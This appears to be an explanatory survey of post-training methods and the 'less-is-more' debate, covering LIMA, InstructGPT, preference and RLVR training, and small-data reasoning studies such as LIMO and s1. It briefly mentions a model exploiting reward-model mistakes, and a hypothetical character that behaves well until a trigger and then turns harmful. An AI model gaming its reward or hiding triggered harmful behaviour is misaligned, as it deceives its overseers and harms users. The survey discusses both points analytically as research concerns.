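# The less-is-more thesis and how frontier developers post-train their models

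## What post-training is and what the less-is-more thesis claims

Developers build a large language model, a program that predicts text, in two phases. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, which shapes how the model behaves and which tasks it can complete.

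The less-is-more thesis is the claim that a small, well-chosen set of examples is enough to post-train a strong base model. How much post-training such a model needs has been in dispute since May 2023, when *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and concluded that limited data of this kind is enough for high-quality answers. Developers of leading models have meanwhile moved towards more stages, more algorithms and more data. Lambert (2026) traces this trend from 2022 onwards in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

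### From base model to assistant

A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. In Lambert's example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more questions like it. Given "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How long is the journey?", it might write a second exercise about another train. It might also give the right answer, since the web is full of worked exercises, but a user could not rely on it to do so.

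Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with a response written by a person or another model. For the train prompt, a contractor might write that the journey takes 3 hours and 25 minutes and show the steps. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that response. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually exclude the prompt so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

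Preference training uses comparisons, each a judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another. For example, two responses to the train prompt may both arrive at 3 hours 25 minutes, one by counting from 9:40 to 12:40 and then to 13:05, the other after four paragraphs on how to read a timetable. A labeler picks the shorter one. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, and unlike a demonstration, a comparison also gives the model an example of what to avoid.

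In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on comparisons between preferred and rejected responses so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler because it trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO also doesn't require generating new responses during training.

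Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the labeler with a program. The model attempts the train problem several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The program checks whether the final answer is 3:25 and returns a reward of one or zero. The training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely, without anyone supplying a worked solution. For programming tasks, the program runs tests on the model's code. For longer work, developers build an RL environment, a repeatable task setting with a goal, tools and a grader. A typical recipe now combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in post-trained models.

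Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another, overlaps with these methods. If a stronger model writes the answer to the train problem, the developer needs only some computing to get a demonstration. When the student model trains on token probabilities, it learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to many possible next tokens at each step, which give it more information than the teacher's chosen token alone.

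### InstructGPT's three stages

The historical template for such a recipe is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote some of the prompts. The rest came from customers who had tried earlier versions.

| Stage | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Total for training | Human work per prompt |
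|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Write a response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Rank four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | None |

A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore kept all the comparisons from one prompt together as one training item.

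For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the reward model r learns by minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over the pairs, where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one response. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means about 73%.

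In the last stage, the model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's weights. PPO maximises the score minus a penalty, β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ), which grows as the model's probabilities drift from those it had after supervised fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The main version of InstructGPT also kept training on some pretraining text, to protect its performance on academic benchmarks. The 31,144 prompts used in this stage have no human labels, but the stage still depends on the rankings used to train the reward model.

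### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that such training mostly brings out what is already there is older than LIMA. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, said the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI argued that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. The largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

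Zhou and colleagues put the idea in a stronger form and named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. Alignment here means fitting a model to users' instructions and preferences, which is narrower than the word's meaning in most writing on AI safety. They infer that if the hypothesis is correct, and if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a rather small set of examples could be enough to tune a pretrained model. This inference is the part of their argument that an experiment with 1,000 examples can test directly.

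In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that LIMA leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and that this has let supporters and critics talk past each other. Supporters variously cite evidence that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, or that a good prompt is enough without any training. Critics assume that if a base model really has a capability, performance should level off after very little training, so they count slow improvement against the hypothesis.

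Their remedy is a measure they call task complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. A program that solves school word problems from scratch would be very long. A program that can use a base model's weights may need to add only a prompt, a small file of parameter changes or a few training examples. In these terms, the hypothesis is that, for many tasks of practical interest, access to a pretrained model reduces the required program from very long to short. They don't specify how short the program must be or what score it must reach, because they see no principled way to set either threshold.

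### Three claims that need separating

Arguments about LIMA tend to run together three claims:

- A model's capabilities come from pretraining.
- A few demonstrations are enough for supervised fine-tuning.
- A strong base model needs little post-training of any kind.

The hypothesis is about where capabilities come from. LIMA concludes in its abstract that limited instruction data is enough, which is a claim about demonstrations. The paper also stresses the importance of pretraining relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The broadest reading of this is that developers could do without most of their post-training.

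A model can acquire a capability in pretraining and still need a great deal of post-training to make it usable. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of hard problem in 2% of attempts. It has the capability in an ordinary sense, but a user who asks once will nearly always get a wrong answer. A developer would need about 500,000 rollouts to collect one correct attempt at each of 10,000 such problems, and making the model succeed reliably could take many more.

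Task complexity leads to the same conclusion. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure it by the length of the finished program and leave out the procedure that found it. A safe's combination may be only six digits long and still take a million tries to find. Similarly, a small amount of information can separate a base model from a good assistant even if that information takes a lot of work to find.

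A developer can use few demonstrations and still do a lot of post-training. For example, it can teach the question-and-answer format with a thousand demonstrations and then run reinforcement learning for weeks.

People who know the field well have held both that capabilities come mostly from the base model and that post-training takes a lot of work. OpenAI wrote of unlocking existing capabilities and still paid contractors to rank responses to tens of thousands of prompts. Lambert defends an "elicitation" view, in which post-training brings out capabilities the base model already has. He compares this to Formula 1 teams, which start the year with a chassis and engine and then find most of their speed through months of work on everything around them. On this view the base model sets most of the final model's potential, but realising it takes a lot of work, so Lambert thinks LIMA has some of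 the right intuitions but leaves casual readers with the wrong lesson. He expects the elicitation view to hold for lighter recipes and to fit less well as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of frontier compute. If that is right, the claim about where capabilities come from may also fail at the largest scales.

"Little" needs a yardstick as well. InstructGPT's post-training was small as a share of GPT-3's compute, and large next to a thousand examples.

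### What a data count measures

It is tempting to set LIMA's 1,000 examples beside another developer's million and read off a ratio. The units do not allow it.

Even demonstrations vary widely. InstructGPT's responses averaged 38 tokens on contractors' prompts and 88 on customers', for a total of roughly 0.56 million tokens across the 12,725 demonstrations used for training. LIMA had only 1,000 demonstrations, but its responses were so much longer that they total about 0.69 million tokens, giving the model more text to imitate. Many of InstructGPT's demonstrations were also similar to one another, because the team made several from one instruction by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Synthetic datasets vary even more. Lambert puts Alpaca, an early set of 52,000 machine-written examples, at around 10 million tokens. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenThoughts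 3, a collection of long reasoning examples, each have a million examples or more, but Tülu 3 has about 500 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3 about 10 billion.

To make a comparison, a labeler reads responses and chooses between them, which is usually quicker than writing one. Each comparison also teaches the model less, because it records only a single preference, and preferences are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Comparisons are most useful on on-policy data, meaning responses from the current version of the model, so developers buy new ones as the model changes. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks.

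In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, people supply tasks and checkers, and the model generates the rollouts. Each task can be used for one rollout or thousands. A good task with a reliable grader may take an expert days to build, whereas a rollout takes only computing time, a few seconds for the train problem and far more for a long programming job. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information about an attempt, however long it was. The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts, compared with roughly a million demonstrations in its first stage, but neither figure is a count of rollouts.

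Final counts also leave out the work of selection. LIMA's thousand examples exclude everything rejected during selection, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

### What developers disclose

The InstructGPT paper includes a table of prompt counts, which would be unusual for a leading model today. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released full details of how they train the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The fullest accounts come from open projects such as Tülu 3.

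*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, including the size of the training data, the main sources of new human-written and synthetic data, the stages of training and the compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. The 2025 edition replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, adds that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report late.

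IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies can disclose this information if they want to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, but they averaged only 30. The index's question about data size covers the whole model, so a company can earn the point without revealing how many demonstrations, comparisons or rollouts it used.

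## Experiments with about a thousand demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues published LIMA's data sources, training settings and test results in enough detail for others to check the work and repeat parts of it. They started from the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and used only supervised fine-tuning. Later teams fine-tuned other base models on the same examples, and their results support a narrower conclusion than the one in LIMA's abstract.

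### The thousand examples

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a research dataset | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The prompts and responses total about 750,000 tokens. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but more than half of the response text.

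The team wanted varied prompts, with responses all in the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they sampled highly rated questions across 174 sites and took the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. An automatic filter then removed answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers. They selected Reddit examples by hand because Reddit users often vote for jokes. In the 200 examples they wrote themselves, the researchers used a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

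Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. LIMA's responses kept improving after it began to get worse at predicting held-out text, which is usually a sign of overfitting. The team therefore used 50 further prompts to choose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

### Preference results

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of researchers on the team. The paper reports that the two groups had significant contact, so the training and test prompts may share some assumptions. For each prompt, crowd workers saw one response from LIMA and one from another model, and decided whether either was significantly better.

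The five comparison models, all sampled in April 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, and Alpaca 65B, which the team made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA base model on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. The last column below excludes ties.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 24% |
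| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 56% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 67% |

According to the abstract, LIMA's responses were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure includes both wins (18%) and ties (25%). Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equivalent or preferred in 82% of cases.

The paper calls LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 striking because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But the two systems also have different base models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model. Only the comparison with Alpaca keeps the base model fixed. LIMA won that comparison clearly, and by a wider margin when GPT-4 was the judge (64% to 17%). The two datasets differ in source, style and length as well as size, so the result shows that a thousand good examples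 can beat 52,000 worse ones, but not how LIMA would compare with a model trained on 52,000 examples as good as its own.

### Failures and quick repairs

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 25 as excellent and 19 as adequate, and 6 failed to meet the requirements of the prompt. Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled a training example in format. The team added 13 new prompts to the 7 that did not. Of the responses to these 20 prompts, 9 were excellent, 7 were adequate and 4 failed. These results are slightly worse, but the sample is very small.

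LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The team then wrote 10 dialogues, edited 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. In 10 new conversations with the same prompts, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 out of 42 replies to 1 out of 46.

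Formatting also improved with a few added examples. A version trained on 994 examples often ignored instructions about how to structure a response. After the team added six examples with set structures, such as a product page with named sections, the model could write a marketing plan under the requested headings, although the training data contained no marketing plan.

Zhou and colleagues take the dialogue result as evidence that the model had already learned to converse in pretraining, and 30 examples do seem too few to teach it from nothing. The two gaps also help explain why a developer might end up with far more than a thousand examples. The team found each gap only by testing for it, and each needed its own examples. A commercial assistant has a great many uses, so the total can grow large even if each gap takes only a few examples to fix.

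### More examples from one source

The team ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to find out which properties of the data mattered. ChatGPT graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers produced an average grade of 3.83, compared with 3.33 for unfiltered answers from the same sites and 3.49 for 2,000 wikiHow articles. The team attributes the gap between filtered and unfiltered answers to quality. It attributes the gap between Stack Exchange and wikiHow to diversity, since every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question, but acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways. Because the filter removes short answers, some of its benefit may come from length rather than quality.

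The team then doubled the filtered Stack Exchange data four times, from 2,000 examples to 32,000. The grades stayed roughly level.

This result shows that more fine-tuning data of the same kind adds little, but people cite it as evidence that more data doesn't help in general. The additional examples were further questions and answers from the same sites, chosen by the same rules, and included none of the dialogues or formatting examples that had improved LIMA so quickly. To support the broader claim, the team would have had to add a wider range of tasks as well as more examples. The paper's introduction describes diminishing returns when quantity grows without more diverse prompts, but people often leave out that condition when they retell the result.

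The grading instructions given to ChatGPT weaken the evidence further. None of the six grade descriptions mentions whether a response is correct. The top grade requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and a response can miss it through poor organisation alone. If the extra examples had made the model's answers more accurate without changing how they looked, the grades might have stayed the same.

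### The forum critique

A forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, called the LIMA paper misleading. Its objections vary in strength.

The complaint about ties is correct. The post estimates how the comparisons would have gone without them by assuming that raters' preferences follow a bell curve and that raters call a tie when the difference is small. On this estimate, LIMA wins 29% of comparisons against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. The complaint applies mainly to the abstract, though, because the paper prints the full results and LIMA still leads two of the five models.

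The post also doubts that these numbers show LIMA competing with the state of the art. One commenter replied that GPT-4 was the best model available, which made it an unusually hard comparison. That is a fair defence of LIMA as an assistant, but it gives less support to the paper's argument about pretraining and reinforcement learning. Testing that argument required a comparison with a model trained from the same LLaMA base using RLHF.

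A more serious objection is that a test of average preference can miss rare failures. According to the post, developers use RLHF to make false, abusive or harmful responses rarer, but a model that abused its users in one response out of ten might still win most of its comparisons. LIMA's test was poorly suited to finding such failures because it used a single response to each of 300 prompts. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. They did run a small safety test, but they chose most of the prompts themselves and did not give the same prompts to the rival models.

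The paper also reports no results on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some commenters defended the omission, arguing that such benchmarks measure capabilities, which this sort of training rarely improves, and that many are badly designed or have leaked into training data. But LIMA's hypothesis is partly about capabilities. If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, the LLaMA base, LIMA and Alpaca 65B should have about the same amount of knowledge, which a benchmark could have tested directly.

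The post's last argument is more speculative. Its author argues that fine-tuning on a small set of good examples can't rule out a character who behaves well until some trigger and then turns harmful, because the examples are also consistent with that character. A commenter answered that the superficial alignment hypothesis was never a claim that fine-tuning would eliminate bad responses. Much of this disagreement arises because the paper proposes that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model but doesn't define what would be sufficient. Six failures in 50 might be acceptable in a research prototype but would be a serious problem in a product with millions of users.

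### When benchmarks and judges disagree

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the missing benchmarks. They fine-tuned two MosaicML base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's examples and, for comparison, on MosaicML's own instruction datasets. Those datasets, with 59,300 examples for the smaller model and 56,200 for the larger, consist mostly of short questions and answers, along with tasks such as reading comprehension. The researchers tested every model on 34 benchmarks and asked GPT-4 to compare responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

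Training on LIMA's examples raised benchmark scores above the base models', but training on the larger datasets raised them further. GPT-4 nevertheless chose the LIMA-trained model's answers over those of models trained on the larger datasets in 55% of comparisons with the smaller base model and 61% with the larger. The LIMA-trained models tended to write longer answers with bullet points.

To check whether dataset size explained the benchmark gap, Jha and colleagues trained the smaller model on a random subset of 5,000 examples and the larger on 1,000. These models did as well on the benchmarks as those trained on the full datasets. Adding LIMA's 1,000 examples to the subsets produced models that did well on both the benchmarks and GPT-4's comparisons. Their benchmark scores came close to those from the full datasets, and GPT-4 preferred their responses to the LIMA-trained models' in 65.1%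 of comparisons at the smaller size and 46.7% at the larger.

This is better evidence for the less-is-more thesis than LIMA's own ablation, because it measures accuracy and nobody handpicked the subsets. It also makes the thesis more specific, since a few thousand examples were enough when they covered the kinds of task in the test.

GPT-4's judgments are weak evidence that the number of examples still mattered for open-ended writing. At the larger model size, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on 1,000 random examples to the LIMA-trained model in 20.5% of comparisons, and it preferred the model trained on all 56,200 examples to the LIMA-trained model in 39.3%. The additional examples seem to have improved the responses without changing the benchmark average. The team trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

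### Raters who mistake style for ability

A few months earlier, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, had found a similar split with human raters. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal or better.

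Benchmark scores improved little or not at all. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The team thinks the score fell partly because the training data was conversational and the test requires short answers. Coding and general knowledge didn't improve either, even as the team increased the training data to 150 million tokens.

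The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on the full 150 million tokens. A second response from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of LLaMA's responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm with ChatGPT's usual overview, list of points and summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers who lacked expertise or time to check could easily miss such errors.

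LIMA's main evaluation also relied on crowd workers, with no separate check of accuracy, so some of its wins may reflect presentation. Although the imitation study weakens LIMA's evidence, it supports LIMA's hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that capabilities come mainly from pretraining, because a larger base model improved benchmark scores while more imitation data did not. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* also supports the hypothesis, since its experiments closed much of the gap between base and tuned models through prompting alone.

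One exception was data aimed at a particular task. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's, while a much larger general collection had not helped. Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to give the short, exact answers that score well.

Language models show similar preferences when they act as judges. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open datasets for instruction tuning, compared GPT-4 with a dummy judge that always picks the response with more distinct tokens. Across the models in the study, a linear fit on the dummy's win rates explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's. Better models may also write fuller answers, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 simply rewards length. Still, a high win rate with GPT-4 as judge is weak evidence of ability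 unless something else confirms it.

### Choosing the longest responses

If judges favour long, detailed answers, careful curation may matter less than LIMA suggests. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, a selection rule that requires no judgment. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA-trained model in 28.3%.

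An earlier method for filtering the same data would have rejected most of these examples, because it kept only those that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of these 3.5. But length can't be the whole explanation. LIMA's training responses are on average more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca responses, yet the models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. On the larger Llama-2-13B, LIMA's examples also did better than the longest Alpaca ones.

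Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that judges simply preferred long answers. They forced models trained on other Alpaca data to write more, and the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. They also let their best model write longer answers, and its win rate barely changed even though the average length rose from 1,801 to 2,478 tokens. When they asked people to ignore length, the model won 71% of 425 comparisons with one trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

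These checks make it unlikely that the judges chose answers by length alone. They are weaker evidence against the judges favoring detail and structure, which a model may learn from long examples and keep when its answers are shortened. The human study also didn't include LIMA. On a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, LIMA's examples raised the base model's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the longest Alpaca examples added only about one point. LIMA's curation therefore seems to have had some value that GPT-4's preferences didn't reflect.

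The study's most impressive result came after GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the 1,000 responses to improve their style, structure and detail. Llama-2-7B trained on the rewritten responses won 6.0% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. With random noise added during training, a technique called NEFTune, it won 7.9%. Meta's own Llama-2-Chat-7B, trained on 27,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference comparisons, won 5.0%.

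This result supports using small data, but AlpacaEval measures only which response a judge prefers, and the study didn't examine safety, one of the things developers use comparisons to improve. The thousand examples also relied heavily on earlier post-training. DaVinci003, a model trained with RLHF, wrote the original Alpaca responses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved them. A developer who distils from such models needs few examples partly because others have already collected the comparisons used to train them.

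### Later tests of selection

The idea has held up best on narrow tasks. *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of AI agents that identify themes in qualitative data, tested sets of 100 to 900 demonstrations. Most of the improvement came by 300, and larger sets mainly made the results more consistent between runs.

For general assistants, researchers turned to choosing good subsets from much larger pools. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested selection methods on two datasets of about a million examples and found that nearly all of them struggled to beat random choice by a significant margin. Diversity mattered more than quality scores, and filtering by length was an efficient and stable way to improve results. These findings fit LIMA's ablations and the success of the longest responses. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) covered pools of up to six million examples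 and found that most methods did not improve as the pool grew. Two did, and the better one beat random selection by about two points on average when choosing hundreds of thousands to millions of examples. Selection can still help at that scale, but by much less than LIMA's win over Alpaca might suggest.

LIMA is now remembered mainly as a lesson about data quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches a "LIMA Principle" that 1,000 curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. It lists factual accuracy among the requirements, although LIMA's tests never measured it separately. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likens the approach to a teacher whose few good examples help students more than days with poor material. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats LIMA's result, but also cites work on scaling laws and says that the amount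 of data is crucial for better performance.

The two ideas are compatible in practice. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that was first fine-tuned on a broad mixture of data until the gains levelled off. For mathematics and code, its developers then had a stronger model describe its remaining errors, turned those descriptions into search queries, and retrieved similar examples from a large pool. This final phase used 512,000 carefully selected examples.

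## Experiments that draw out reasoning with few examples

LIMA's evaluation depended on judges who might reward style. Competition mathematics largely avoids that weakness because a program can check each answer. In 2025 several teams extended the less-is-more thesis to mathematics, first with about a thousand worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning on a single problem. Accuracy rose sharply on Alibaba's Qwen models, which most of these teams used. Later experiments traced much of the gain to abilities the models already had, and some of it to how researchers had measured accuracy.

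### LIMO and its two conditions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Ye and colleagues have since revised the work and keep the 817 examples in their repository as a legacy release. The scores below come from the first version. Alibaba had already post-trained the model, as "Instruct" in its name indicates, so LIMO didn't start from a base model in the strict sense.

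Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples can bring out complex reasoning under two conditions. The model must already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the examples must show it how to use that knowledge, through long solutions that break a problem into steps and check the results. If both conditions hold, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how hard the task is. They think the conditions have been met only recently. They estimate that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, twice as much as Llama 2's entire training data. Newer models can also reason at much greater length before answering.

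The team started with tens of millions of candidate problems. It discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 solved too often, and sampled the rest across topics. It collected solutions from official sources, human experts and several models, kept those with correct answers, and selected the clearest and most thoroughly checked.

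| Training data added to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

AIME is a hard American school math competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. The paper's abstract contrasts LIMO's 57.1% on AIME with 6.5% for earlier fine-tuned models. The 6.5% is from the NuminaMath model, which did worse than the starting model did before further training. OpenThoughts, whose solutions DeepSeek-R1 wrote, is a better comparison. LIMO beats it by 7 points on AIME and 14.5 on average, but OpenThoughts also covers science, coding and puzzles, so the two datasets differ in more than size.

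The team tested each condition separately. It trained models on the same 500 problems with solutions of different quality, and the model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. To test the role of prior knowledge, it trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code, on the 817 LIMO examples. That model scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. Alibaba had post-trained both models, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but 817 good examples were clearly not enough by themselves.

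Another of the team's experiments suggests that the elaborate selection of problems mattered less than the model that wrote the solutions. Training on 500 randomly chosen problems from past AIME papers, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, raised the AIME score from 16.5% to 51.5%, compared with 57.1% for LIMO.

### s1 and its thousand traces

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same starting model. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer each one with a reasoning trace, the working a model produces before its final answer. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve. They selected 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

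"s1: Simple test-time scaling" also introduced budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program can suppress the stop signal and add the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
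| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The starting model scores 26.7% on AIME here and 16.5% in LIMO's table. The two teams sampled answers differently. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so small differences between models on this test mean little.

The same problem affects s1's comparison with more data. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the selected thousand under matching conditions. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full pool offers no substantial gain, but their 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one, so the gain could still be sizeable. The evidence that selection helped is stronger, since a random thousand scored only 36.7%. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored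 72.6%, and the s1 team leaves open whether a thousand examples could match that.

Only 53.6% of the thousand traces reached a correct answer. The model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them, but it could have learned to reason at length and check its steps. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was already present and that fine-tuning "just activates it", which they compare with LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the result as evidence that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights.

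Some of the ability that the thousand traces activated may instead have come from Alibaba's post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretrained models could score well on the tasks studied, but often only with megabytes or gigabytes of added information. Post-trained versions needed several orders of magnitude less. A small dataset can therefore improve an instruct model more than the base model it was trained from.

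### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set the furthest, to a single problem. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included the same one produced almost identical scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

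Another problem, which asks what wind speed would produce a certain pressure on a sail, worked about as well. The base model could usually do everything up to the last step, the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts before any training. The dataset's official answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

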